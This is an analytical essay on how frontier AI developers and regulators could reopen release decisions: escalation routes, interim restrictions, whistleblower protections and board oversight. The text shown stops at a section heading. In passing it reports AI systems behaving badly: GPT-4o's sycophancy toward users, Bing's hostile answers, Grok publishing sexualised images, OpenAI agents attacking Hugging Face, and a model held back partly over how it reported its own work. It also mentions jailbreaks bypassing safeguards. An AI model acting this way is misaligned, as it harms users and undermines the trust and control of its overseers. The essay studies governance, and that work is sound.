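Until February 2026, someone who wanted to reopen a release at Anthropic could appeal to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, whatever competitors did. On a natural reading, this commitment also covered models already in use, so evidence that a safeguard had failed would have obliged the company to repair it or stop offering the model.

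The old promise was unconditional, but Anthropic decided which safeguards were adequate, so it could change what the promise required without breaking it. In May 2025, for example, it revised its security standard for dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model's weights. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could do this and that the main dangers did not depend on such theft.

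Anthropic gave up the promise because a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones set the pace, which is also why it ties its commitments to competitors. The company argued that such a developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models in advance was too rigid.

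Anthropic still commits to delay development and release if it has a significant lead but no strong safety argument, or if its competitors all have a strong safety argument and it has not yet matched their safeguards. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

A model below that threshold could still help a novice make a nerve agent. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against this, and would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where it has not committed to one. The earlier promise would have required Anthropic to withdraw the model if those protections failed after release, but no commitment in the policy would.

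Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either commitment to delay now applies. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article based on a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, but it is unclear which part. The article adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

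Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risks are under control. thezvi reports this objection and Dario Amodei's reply, which lists sacrifices the company has made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. They are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put safety first, but they don't resolve Calvin's objection, because a commitment matters most when the leaders would rather not keep it.

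Anthropic's argument is strongest when applied to a long halt to development, during which competitors could overtake the company. It is weaker when applied to withdrawing one released model, since Anthropic could keep its researchers at work and offer customers an older version. The current policy treats the two cases alike, but Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to withdraw released models whose safeguards fail and made only its promise to stop development depend on competitors.

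At the end of November Amodei announced a delay that neither commitment had visibly required. Besides the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January for its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to slow down alone. But it was voluntary, and nothing in the policy would stop the chief executive and the RSO from ending it early.

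## Who can reopen a decision at Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publish safety frameworks that deal mainly with the approval a model needs before release. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon name nobody who can require them to reconsider a release afterwards. xAI lists events that may lead to a new evaluation, but does not promise to carry one out.

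Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both came out in April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, dates from February, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the oldest, from early 2025. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year, so a newer version may exist.

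| Company | Who approves a release | Who can call for reconsideration | Who can restrict the model meanwhile | Stated role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated | Not stated | Oversees the framework; no stated role in single releases |
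| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or, on one reading, the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated | Not stated | Oversees product and regulatory compliance; no stated role in single releases |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | The company; its rules on accepting risk name no person or body | Staff can escalate incidents, but the incident rules give them no right to a new decision | The company may shut a system down; the incident rules name no officer | None in the rules on accepting risk or handling incidents |

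Managers at all five companies need no special rule to withdraw a product, and directors can normally overrule managers. The companies may have internal manuals that cover some of what their published frameworks omit. But an employee who reads only their company's published framework would not learn whom to ask for a new decision, or whether that person would have to respond.

Weak governance rules are common among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published commitments and gave the median developer 20% for risk governance. A developer that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between these scores was larger than for any other part of risk management. The study gives one possible explanation, which is that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while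 methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. A company that wanted better rules could therefore copy many of them.

### The people who approve

Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's capability thresholds can generally go to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that approves model releases and may be the same body. The framework's one short paragraph on governance mentions "escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin.

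Google also reviews applications for launch separately from the models they use. If the Launch Review forum reopened its decision on a model, someone would still have to decide what to do about each product that relied on the model. The rules at a company with many products should specify whether withdrawing a model automatically withdraws it from all of them.

Microsoft's executive officers decide whether to release a model based on a written recommendation. The recommendation must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The officers must also check that staff prepared the recommendation in good faith. If the officers later learned that a team had left out a bad test result, they would have a clear reason to reopen the decision. But they can delegate the approval, so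 a complaint about the omission might go to a delegate who had relied on that team. Microsoft could avoid this by sending any reconsideration to the officer who delegated the decision.

Meta has two inconsistent rules on who approves a release. One lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve it, while the other requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Before a launch, Meta can satisfy both by having the Chief AI Officer approve. After a launch, the director might want to withdraw a model that the Chief AI Officer wants to keep. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and would presumably prevail. Meta could strengthen the director's position by letting either of them restrict a model until both agree to restore it.

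At Amazon, if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the testers report the result to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Two of the three work outside that team, which makes it harder for the team to keep a bad result to itself. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards before making what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". The reporting rule covers only evaluations that exceed a threshold, although it would also make sense to report bad news after a release to the same three people.

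### New evidence after a release

The frameworks are better at detecting increases in a model's capabilities than at dealing with failures of its safeguards. In the earlier nerve-agent example, the model's capabilities don't change when outsiders bypass its safeguard, but the reason for releasing it may no longer hold.

Google DeepMind comes closest to sending this problem back to the people who approved the release. It may update a safety case in response to incidents or other evidence from a model's use, and it must submit any material update to the governance function for review. But someone first has to decide that an update is needed and that it is material, and the only results the framework mentions are changes to the safety case or the risk assessment, not withdrawal.

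Like Anthropic, Google may argue that its model adds little to the risk that a competitor's model already poses. The reviewers could therefore learn that a safeguard had failed and still confirm the release. That argument would no longer hold if the competitor fixed or withdrew its model, so a company that relies on it should commit to reopening its own decision if that happens.

At least every six months, Microsoft tests the models its framework covers for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, that tend to come before dangerous ones. It also repeats its deeper tests if a released model's risks change materially, for example because customers can now train it further. A new jailbreak would probably go through incident response instead. Microsoft promises to investigate serious incidents and apply fixes, but doesn't say who must decide whether the model should stay in use.

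Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. On a natural reading, this promise covers a model that customers already use. But it appears in a passage on testing safeguards before release, so a manager could argue that it applies only to new models. Microsoft could settle the point by adding "including models already released".

Meta must promptly update its published report on a model if changed circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. Meta's examples are a major incident and a move from closed access to published weights. The update informs the public, but it doesn't require anyone to decide again on the release.

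Meta also gives an unusually specific example of its release standard. On one test of questions that could help someone develop biological weapons, a model that needs safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks on the safeguards. If a new jailbreak cut the second figure to 25%, the model would no longer meet the standard for its own release. Meta requires safeguards throughout the life of such a model, so an employee could report a breach. The report would go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so it would reach the people who approve releases.

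The April revision made it easier for a Meta model to reach the high and critical risk levels. A model now generally has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas it previously had to "uniquely enable" one. Meta also softened the labels for these levels, changing high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". More models may therefore reach these levels, but someone who wants to withdraw one can no longer cite a label that clearly rules out release and will have to argue that the safeguards are not good enough.

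Amazon retests a released model before any major update that could meaningfully increase its capabilities. This rule does not cover new evidence about an unchanged model. Amazon has a separate process for fixing jailbreaks and other safety incidents, but its framework does not connect that process to the leaders who approved the release.

xAI has the best list of triggers. It may evaluate a model again when it releases an update, when a serious incident occurs, when a new use or integration materially increases risk, or when it has reason to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has materially changed. The last would cover the failed nerve-agent safeguard. The weakness is the word "may". xAI commits itself to a full assessment of its frontier models only once a year. If it promised to evaluate a model within, say, five days of any of these events and to send the result to a named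 person, it would have a workable rule for reopening decisions.

### A model unit inside a larger company

A board at OpenAI or Anthropic oversees a company whose main business is AI models. The boards of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also oversee businesses such as advertising, cloud computing and online shopping. They may never discuss a release that would dominate a board meeting at Anthropic. xAI was a separate company until February 2026, when Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX.

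A company with large profits from other businesses can more easily afford to lose the income from one model. But if it has built that model into its search engine, office software or social network, withdrawing the model will also hurt the managers of those products, who will probably resist, perhaps more strongly than the model's own developers.

Where the frameworks mention a board, they give it general oversight. Microsoft adds independent internal audit, and Meta has an internal governance function that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. These checks can show whether staff followed the rules, but are less likely to catch a decision that was made correctly and later became wrong because the evidence changed.

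Founders who control most of the shareholder votes can also make a board less powerful than it looks. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, where he is also chief executive and board chair. Meta's directors could vote to withdraw a model against his wishes, but he could then replace them. Musk similarly controls SpaceX. No shareholder has a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon.

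Other shareholders can do little about a particular release except file proposals for a vote at the annual meeting, and most of these proposals only advise the board. In May 2024, about 10% of the votes at Amazon supported a shareholder proposal to create a board committee on AI. Such a committee could have been given the power to reopen release decisions, but the board could have refused to create it even if the proposal had passed.

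When a founder controls a company, the overall vote on a shareholder proposal doesn't show how the other shareholders voted. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and it receives 20%, half of the remaining votes supported it. Directors would need to look at the vote among outside investors to tell whether those investors were worried, but that vote still couldn't force the board to act.

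A large company can give its board a bigger part in these decisions, as Naver does. Naver is a South Korean internet company and one of the twelve developers in METR's comparison of safety policies. Under its 2024 AI Safety Framework, teams discuss risks at a centre for AI research, a working group on risk management chooses which issues to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The working group therefore has something close to the power to call for a decision to be reopened. It can also keep an issue from the board, so anyone who copies this arrangement should give the board a second source of information.

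### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI tried a different arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021. The board was a committee of people from both companies, separate from their boards of directors. Microsoft could put an OpenAI model into its own products, and the board was meant to deal with this problem, which a single company's framework can't solve.

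In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) describes a dispute over this test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that some employees believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

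Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Microsoft's admission confirms the most important part of Kokotajlo's account, that a test reached the public without the required review. His claim about what the board did next is weaker evidence because he was repeating what colleagues told him. The board may have discussed the test and found it harmless, but neither company has published reasons for such a finding.

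OpenAI's directors had also heard nothing from management. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that an employee stopped one of the outside directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and told the director about the missing approval. Altman had not mentioned it in the meeting. The directors had the legal authority to act on the test, but they learned of it only because the employee happened to tell one of them.

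Microsoft released its Bing chatbot more widely in February 2023. When long conversations produced hostile and bizarre answers, the company limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. The Bing team announced the limits, and the joint board had no visible part in the decision. A product team could therefore restrict the model within days.

A joint board needs rules that bind both companies. The simplest protection before a release is a technical one, where the developer withholds the model until the board records its approval. After a release, each company should be able to call a meeting on its own and should have to tell the other about any test on the public, however small. Microsoft's February 2026 framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board. The framework covers another developer's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third as much computing power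 as the original training took, so an OpenAI model that Microsoft offers with little or no retraining could fall outside it.

### The restriction of Grok's image generation

xAI changed a release under public pressure in January 2026. Its chatbot, Grok, could edit photographs on X, the social network that xAI owned. From late December, users asked it to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok published sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. On 9 January the company limited image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers. Users learned of the limit from Grok's automated replies.

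The limit reduced the number of people who could make such images, and payment details made those people easier to identify. But subscribers and people who used Grok outside X could still make the images. On 14 January X's safety account announced that the company had blocked Grok on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This restriction applied to everyone, including subscribers.

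Meanwhile, California's attorney general had demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of these images, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores (Ho, 2026, *California Just Issued the First Major State AI Enforcement Action*). An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that an AI system that causes severe and foreseeable harm of this kind should not remain in use.

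The announcements named no committee, officer or internal procedure. Musk or another manager may have made the decision directly, or safety staff may have pressed for it first. The case shows that a company can quickly restrict one function of a released model while leaving the rest in use. It is poor evidence that xAI had a working process for reconsidering releases, because the harm was already public and the first restriction did not stop it.

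xAI did have a safety framework at the time. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) dates from 31 December, in the middle of the episode, and covers malicious use and loss of control. Sexualised images of real people could count as malicious use. But the June 2026 version concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, although xAI may add other risks. Under that version, the company may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. An employee who wanted to use this rule against a feature like Grok's image editing might first have to persuade a manager that the framework covered the harm at all.

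## How safety staff bring a concern to those who can act

Most of the people who test AI models cannot call a board meeting or withdraw a product, so if one of them thinks a release was a mistake, they have to persuade someone who can act. Escalation means passing a concern to a person or body with more authority, by a set route and within a set time. Without a set route, a concern can still reach the decision-makers, but they can reject it without explaining why. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model.

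### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI launched a model update despite concerns from some of its expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model before release. These testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had half noticed its sycophancy: the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company chose these results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

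The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI reversed this release within days, but by then users could see the problem. Acting on the testers' doubts before the launch was harder. The decision-makers knew about those doubts but gave them too little weight, partly because of the launch rules. Safety tests could block a launch, but most of them covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. A tester who disliked the model's personality therefore had no recognised ground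 for stopping the launch.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. Consistent with this promise, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because of how the model reported its work. But OpenAI did not specify who could block a launch, so a tester whose manager disagreed would still need a way to take the concern to someone else.

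### An escalation route, step by step

In the invented company's decision record, one tester predicted that outsiders would bypass the nerve-agent safeguard within two months. Suppose she finds a workaround herself six weeks after launch, but her manager thinks it is minor.

Under a good procedure, a safety employee with a concern writes a report that describes the finding, identifies the part of the decision record it contradicts, and proposes a remedy. The report gets a number and a timestamp in a shared log. It goes to her manager and to a second recipient outside her reporting line. Within two working days, one of them must act on it or explain in writing why not. If she disagrees with the answer, she can send her original report to the chair of the board's safety committee. For two years afterwards, nobody may dismiss her, demote her or move her to another job against her will without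 approval from someone outside her reporting line.

| Step | What can fail | How it would show in the records |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Her manager asks her to keep it informal, or files it as a product bug | The test result is weeks older than the report, or a busy testing team has reported nothing for months |
| Second recipient | The recipient asks her manager about it and accepts his view | The recipient's notes show no contact with the tester |
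| Written answer | The answer is "we are looking into it" | Someone closed the case without a decision, or extended it several times without a reason |
| Access to the board | Management sends the committee a milder summary | The log shows an escalation that the committee's minutes omit or describe differently |
| Protection from retaliation | She loses good projects or a bonus, and nobody mentions the report | Her ratings, pay or access to models fall after the report, while her colleagues' do not |

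The second recipient matters because a concern passed up through managers may not reach the top. If a report must go through four managers, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top 41% of the time. Adding a second recipient who can take the report straight to the top, and does so 80% of the time, raises that to 88%. This assumes that the second recipient forms an independent view. If they ask the four managers for theirs instead, most of the gain disappears.

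The log should also send the report to the committee automatically if nobody answers by the two-day deadline. Otherwise the tester has to complain again, this time about the people who ignored her.

Retaliation against staff who report concerns is the hardest failure to detect. Few people file reports, and one employee's lower rating can have many explanations, so an investigation may be inconclusive. Requiring approval to move or dismiss an employee who has filed a report is therefore safer than relying on an inquiry afterwards. Anonymity offers limited protection, because if only three people ran the test, their manager can probably guess who wrote the report.

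### The nuclear regulator's formal review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, lets an employee obtain a formal review of a position the agency has already adopted. The employee files what the agency calls a differing professional opinion. Under the directive that NRC (2023) issued, contractors can file one too. Employees should normally try informal discussion first. The written opinion has to explain what the agency's position is, why the employee disagrees, how serious the issue is for safety, and what may happen if the agency does nothing. It then goes through these stages:

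1. A programme manager screens the opinion, with a target of 10 business days, and may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to settle the matter.
2. If they can't agree, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. If the employee has suggested names, one member should come from that list. The chair cannot be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's own boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position.
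3. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and writes a report. It should ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives.
4. The head of the responsible office, or a deputy, decides and gives reasons. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal.

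An AI developer could copy most of this. A manager cannot refuse the review just because he thinks the employee is wrong, though the programme manager can turn an opinion away on narrower grounds, such as repeating an earlier one without significant new information. The agreed summary is also useful because it makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one the employee asked.

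The 2023 timetable would be much too slow for a released model. The agency aimed to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. The directive does provide for senior managers to act sooner if the public is in immediate danger.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for a decision to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now ranks cases by importance to safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the issue, and has the assigned staff work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that employees use the agency's formal dissent procedures at most about ten times a year, and that many of the cases are not very significant for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also put improving these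 procedures on the agenda of a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff.

Two to four weeks would be a reasonable time to review a released model, provided that someone can restrict it in the meantime. King says the faster reviews will be as thorough as before, but there is little evidence yet. The agency had tried the faster approach in only two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days, and both concerned draft documents rather than established decisions.

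The choice of panel members can also undermine the review. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* criticises a case about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, whose owner had permission to keep operating with one emergency diesel generator unavailable. Management selected three of the panel's members, and one came from the list of Pruett, the employee who objected. A majority sided with management. Management may have been right, and the panel also made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approvals, so the vote doesn't prove bias. But Pruett had little reason to trust the result. It would be fairer to let the employee and the decision-maker each choose one member, and let those two choose the chair.

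### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic's channel is for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the current version, staff can report anonymously or by name and choose among recipients. One is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and another must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

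The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, record its findings, and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Directors benefit from hearing about the unsubstantiated reports. If the company had dismissed four complaints about the same safeguard, they could ask why people kept complaining. But the policy does not specify what an update must contain, so the company might comply by giving only the number of reports. A report filed just after one update might not reach the directors for three months, unless the company confirmed a serious breach sooner. The policy also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require the company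 to reply in writing to the person who made the report.

Under Anthropic's policy, reports about the RSO go to a director, but there is no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who approves releases jointly with the RSO. The policy also does not require the director to be independent of management, and in October 2026 two of the six directors were the company's chief executive and president. Anthropic could fix both problems by naming an outside director to receive reports about either the RSO or the chief executive.

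In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to the separate document that sets out the details, adding reporting channels and letting employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help people who have noticed a problem but are not sure which rule it breaks. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, analysed the document, though perhaps an earlier version, and found that research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel. It also found that Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. AIWI stressed that the document is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published.

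Staff can only object to what they know about, so Anthropic shares its full, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to share them with everyone who had regular clearance, but it narrowed the rule because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely. Everyone with regular clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, but its policy does not specify who those readers are. Management could choose 200 employees without including anyone who had worked on the danger in question. A better rule would include everyone who ran or reviewed the tests behind the report.

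Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who cannot get a concern addressed inside the company can therefore resign and speak publicly, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

### Advising, co-signing and vetoing

A reporting channel gets a concern heard, but how much the concern counts depends on the role safety staff have in the decision. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can reject. A co-signer has to approve a release before it can go ahead. A veto holder can stop a release, even after launch if the rules allow it. If the safety officer is ill or has not read the results, a release that needs the officer's signature has to wait, but it goes ahead if the officer only has a veto.

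OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. Giving safety staff only an advisory role leaves one person clearly responsible for the decision and lets staff mention tentative doubts, because a doubt doesn't by itself cancel a launch. The GPT-4o testers might have kept quiet about a vague feeling if mentioning it had automatically stopped the update. But their experience also shows that a decision-maker can hear a concern and go ahead anyway. A company can partly correct this by requiring anyone who rejects safety advice to write down the reasons and send them to the board's safety committee.

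Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer co-signs decisions to release a model. A co-signer has a personal reason to read the evidence and can bargain for better safeguards before signing. However, each signatory may assume that the other has checked the difficult parts. Co-signers also lose most of their influence at launch, unless the company has to renew the approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a milder arrangement, called the non-concurrence process, in which employees who disagree with a draft document can have managers consider and address their objection before the agency adopts a final position.

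Of these roles, only the veto holder can still act when managers have heard the argument and disagree. A veto is also fast, because its holder doesn't have to convince anyone. The main objection is that safety staff lack some of the relevant information. A tester may not know which customers use a model, and suddenly withdrawing one that hospitals rely on could hurt people. Product teams may also look less hard for risks if they think catching them is the veto holder's job.

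A veto can also put pressure on the person who holds it. Managers who want to launch a model can ignore safety staff who only advise, but they must persuade or replace an employee who has a veto. That employee depends on the company for salary and promotion, and often owns shares in it, so they may use the veto only to prevent a catastrophe and let smaller dangers pass.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how this pressure can work. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in very cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice and wanted the company's recommendation in writing. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, a senior Thiokol manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. With no new evidence from the engineers,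 the vice-president changed his position and the company recommended the launch. All seven people on board died the next day. The pressure fell on the people whose agreement NASA wanted, and the holder of a veto would face the same pressure.

A short veto reduces this problem. If a safety officer's veto lasts until the board's safety committee meets, the officer has to justify only a few days' delay, and managers who want to overturn the veto have to persuade the directors. The board, not the chief executive, should appoint and dismiss the officer. For other safety staff, a right to a formal review like the NRC's is probably better than a veto, because it requires the company to examine their evidence without making them responsible for stopping the product.

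### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Someone also has to check that the company follows its escalation rules. Many companies outside AI divide risk management into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and run a product, who handle its risks from day to day. The second is specialist risk and compliance staff, who set standards and advise and challenge the product teams. The third is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else's controls work and reports directly to the board so that management cannot suppress its findings.

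In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, suggests how AI companies could adopt this model. He argues that it could reveal risks that no team is responsible for, make risk management more effective, and help boards oversee management. At the invented company, the engineers who maintain the nerve-agent safeguard would be the first line, and the tester who found the workaround would probably be in the second. An auditor would check whether she got an answer on time, whether it gave reasons, and whether the committee saw her original report, but would not repeat her test.

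In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors, the third line, could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An auditor who reports to the board would be a good second recipient for the tester's report. If formal disputes were as rare as at the NRC, which has ten or fewer a year, the auditors could read every file and look for the warning signs in the table above.

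Schuett also notes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last limit is serious in AI, where few people understand both auditing and testing for dangerous capabilities. The record elsewhere is also mixed, as many banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis and still took disastrous risks.

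Some AI developers already do part of this, including Microsoft with its internal audit. Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance with its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures. The firm does not assess whether the outcomes were good. It could therefore find that the board had missed a quarterly update, but it would not question a mistaken decision to dismiss a tester's concern if that decision was prompt and well documented.

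### OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's preparedness team did much of the work of a second line because it both tested for severe risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

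OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, OpenAI divided responsibility by subject, but they differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. OpenAI has not published an organisation chart, which might settle the question.

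Dividing the work has advantages, since a biologist judges biological risk better than a generalist does, and a specialist who works beside the product engineers may hear about problems earlier. But specialists may miss a risk that spans their areas. A model might be slightly better than its predecessor at both hacking and working alone for long periods. Each specialist could reasonably accept the change in their own area, even though the two changes together make an attack like the one on Hugging Face possible. Constantin concludes that no single team now has the whole picture, but if OpenAI's account is right, Jain does.

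This makes Jain important to anyone at OpenAI who wants to escalate a concern. She has publicly defended a high bar for release, so a tester might well find her sympathetic. But if all the specialist leaders report to her, none of them is independent enough to receive a complaint about her own decision. The tester would need a way to reach the board's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI has not published one.

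### Whistleblower rules in California's SB 53

Some safety staff also have legal protection under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most computationally demanding models. A developer may not stop these employees from reporting certain dangers, or punish them for it, if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

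The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a chemical weapon that a model helped to create, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A reliable way to bypass the nerve-agent safeguard could well qualify, but GPT-4o's flattery almost certainly would not have. The act also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of one does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

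Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report. These rules fill two of the gaps in Anthropic's published policy, which doesn't require updates to the person who reported or make special provision for a report about the chief executive.

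If an employee sues over retaliation, they must show that the report more likely than not contributed to how the company treated them. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, a court can order the company to pay their legal fees. A dated log would help the employee by proving that the report came before the bad rating or the dismissal.

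SB 53's special protection doesn't cover contractors, or engineers who come across a danger but aren't responsible for safety risks. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but a release can be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 also doesn't give anyone the power to call for a company to reopen a release decision. A company could investigate the tester's report, update her every month and its directors every quarter, and keep the model in use throughout.

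## Stopping or restricting a model while its release is reconsidered

Even after a concern reaches the right people, the model may stay in use for weeks while they study the concern. A company therefore needs a rule on interim restrictions, the temporary stops or limits that apply while someone reconsiders a release. The rule has to specify who may order a restriction, how severe it may be, and who may lift it.

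### Why the interim rule can settle the matter

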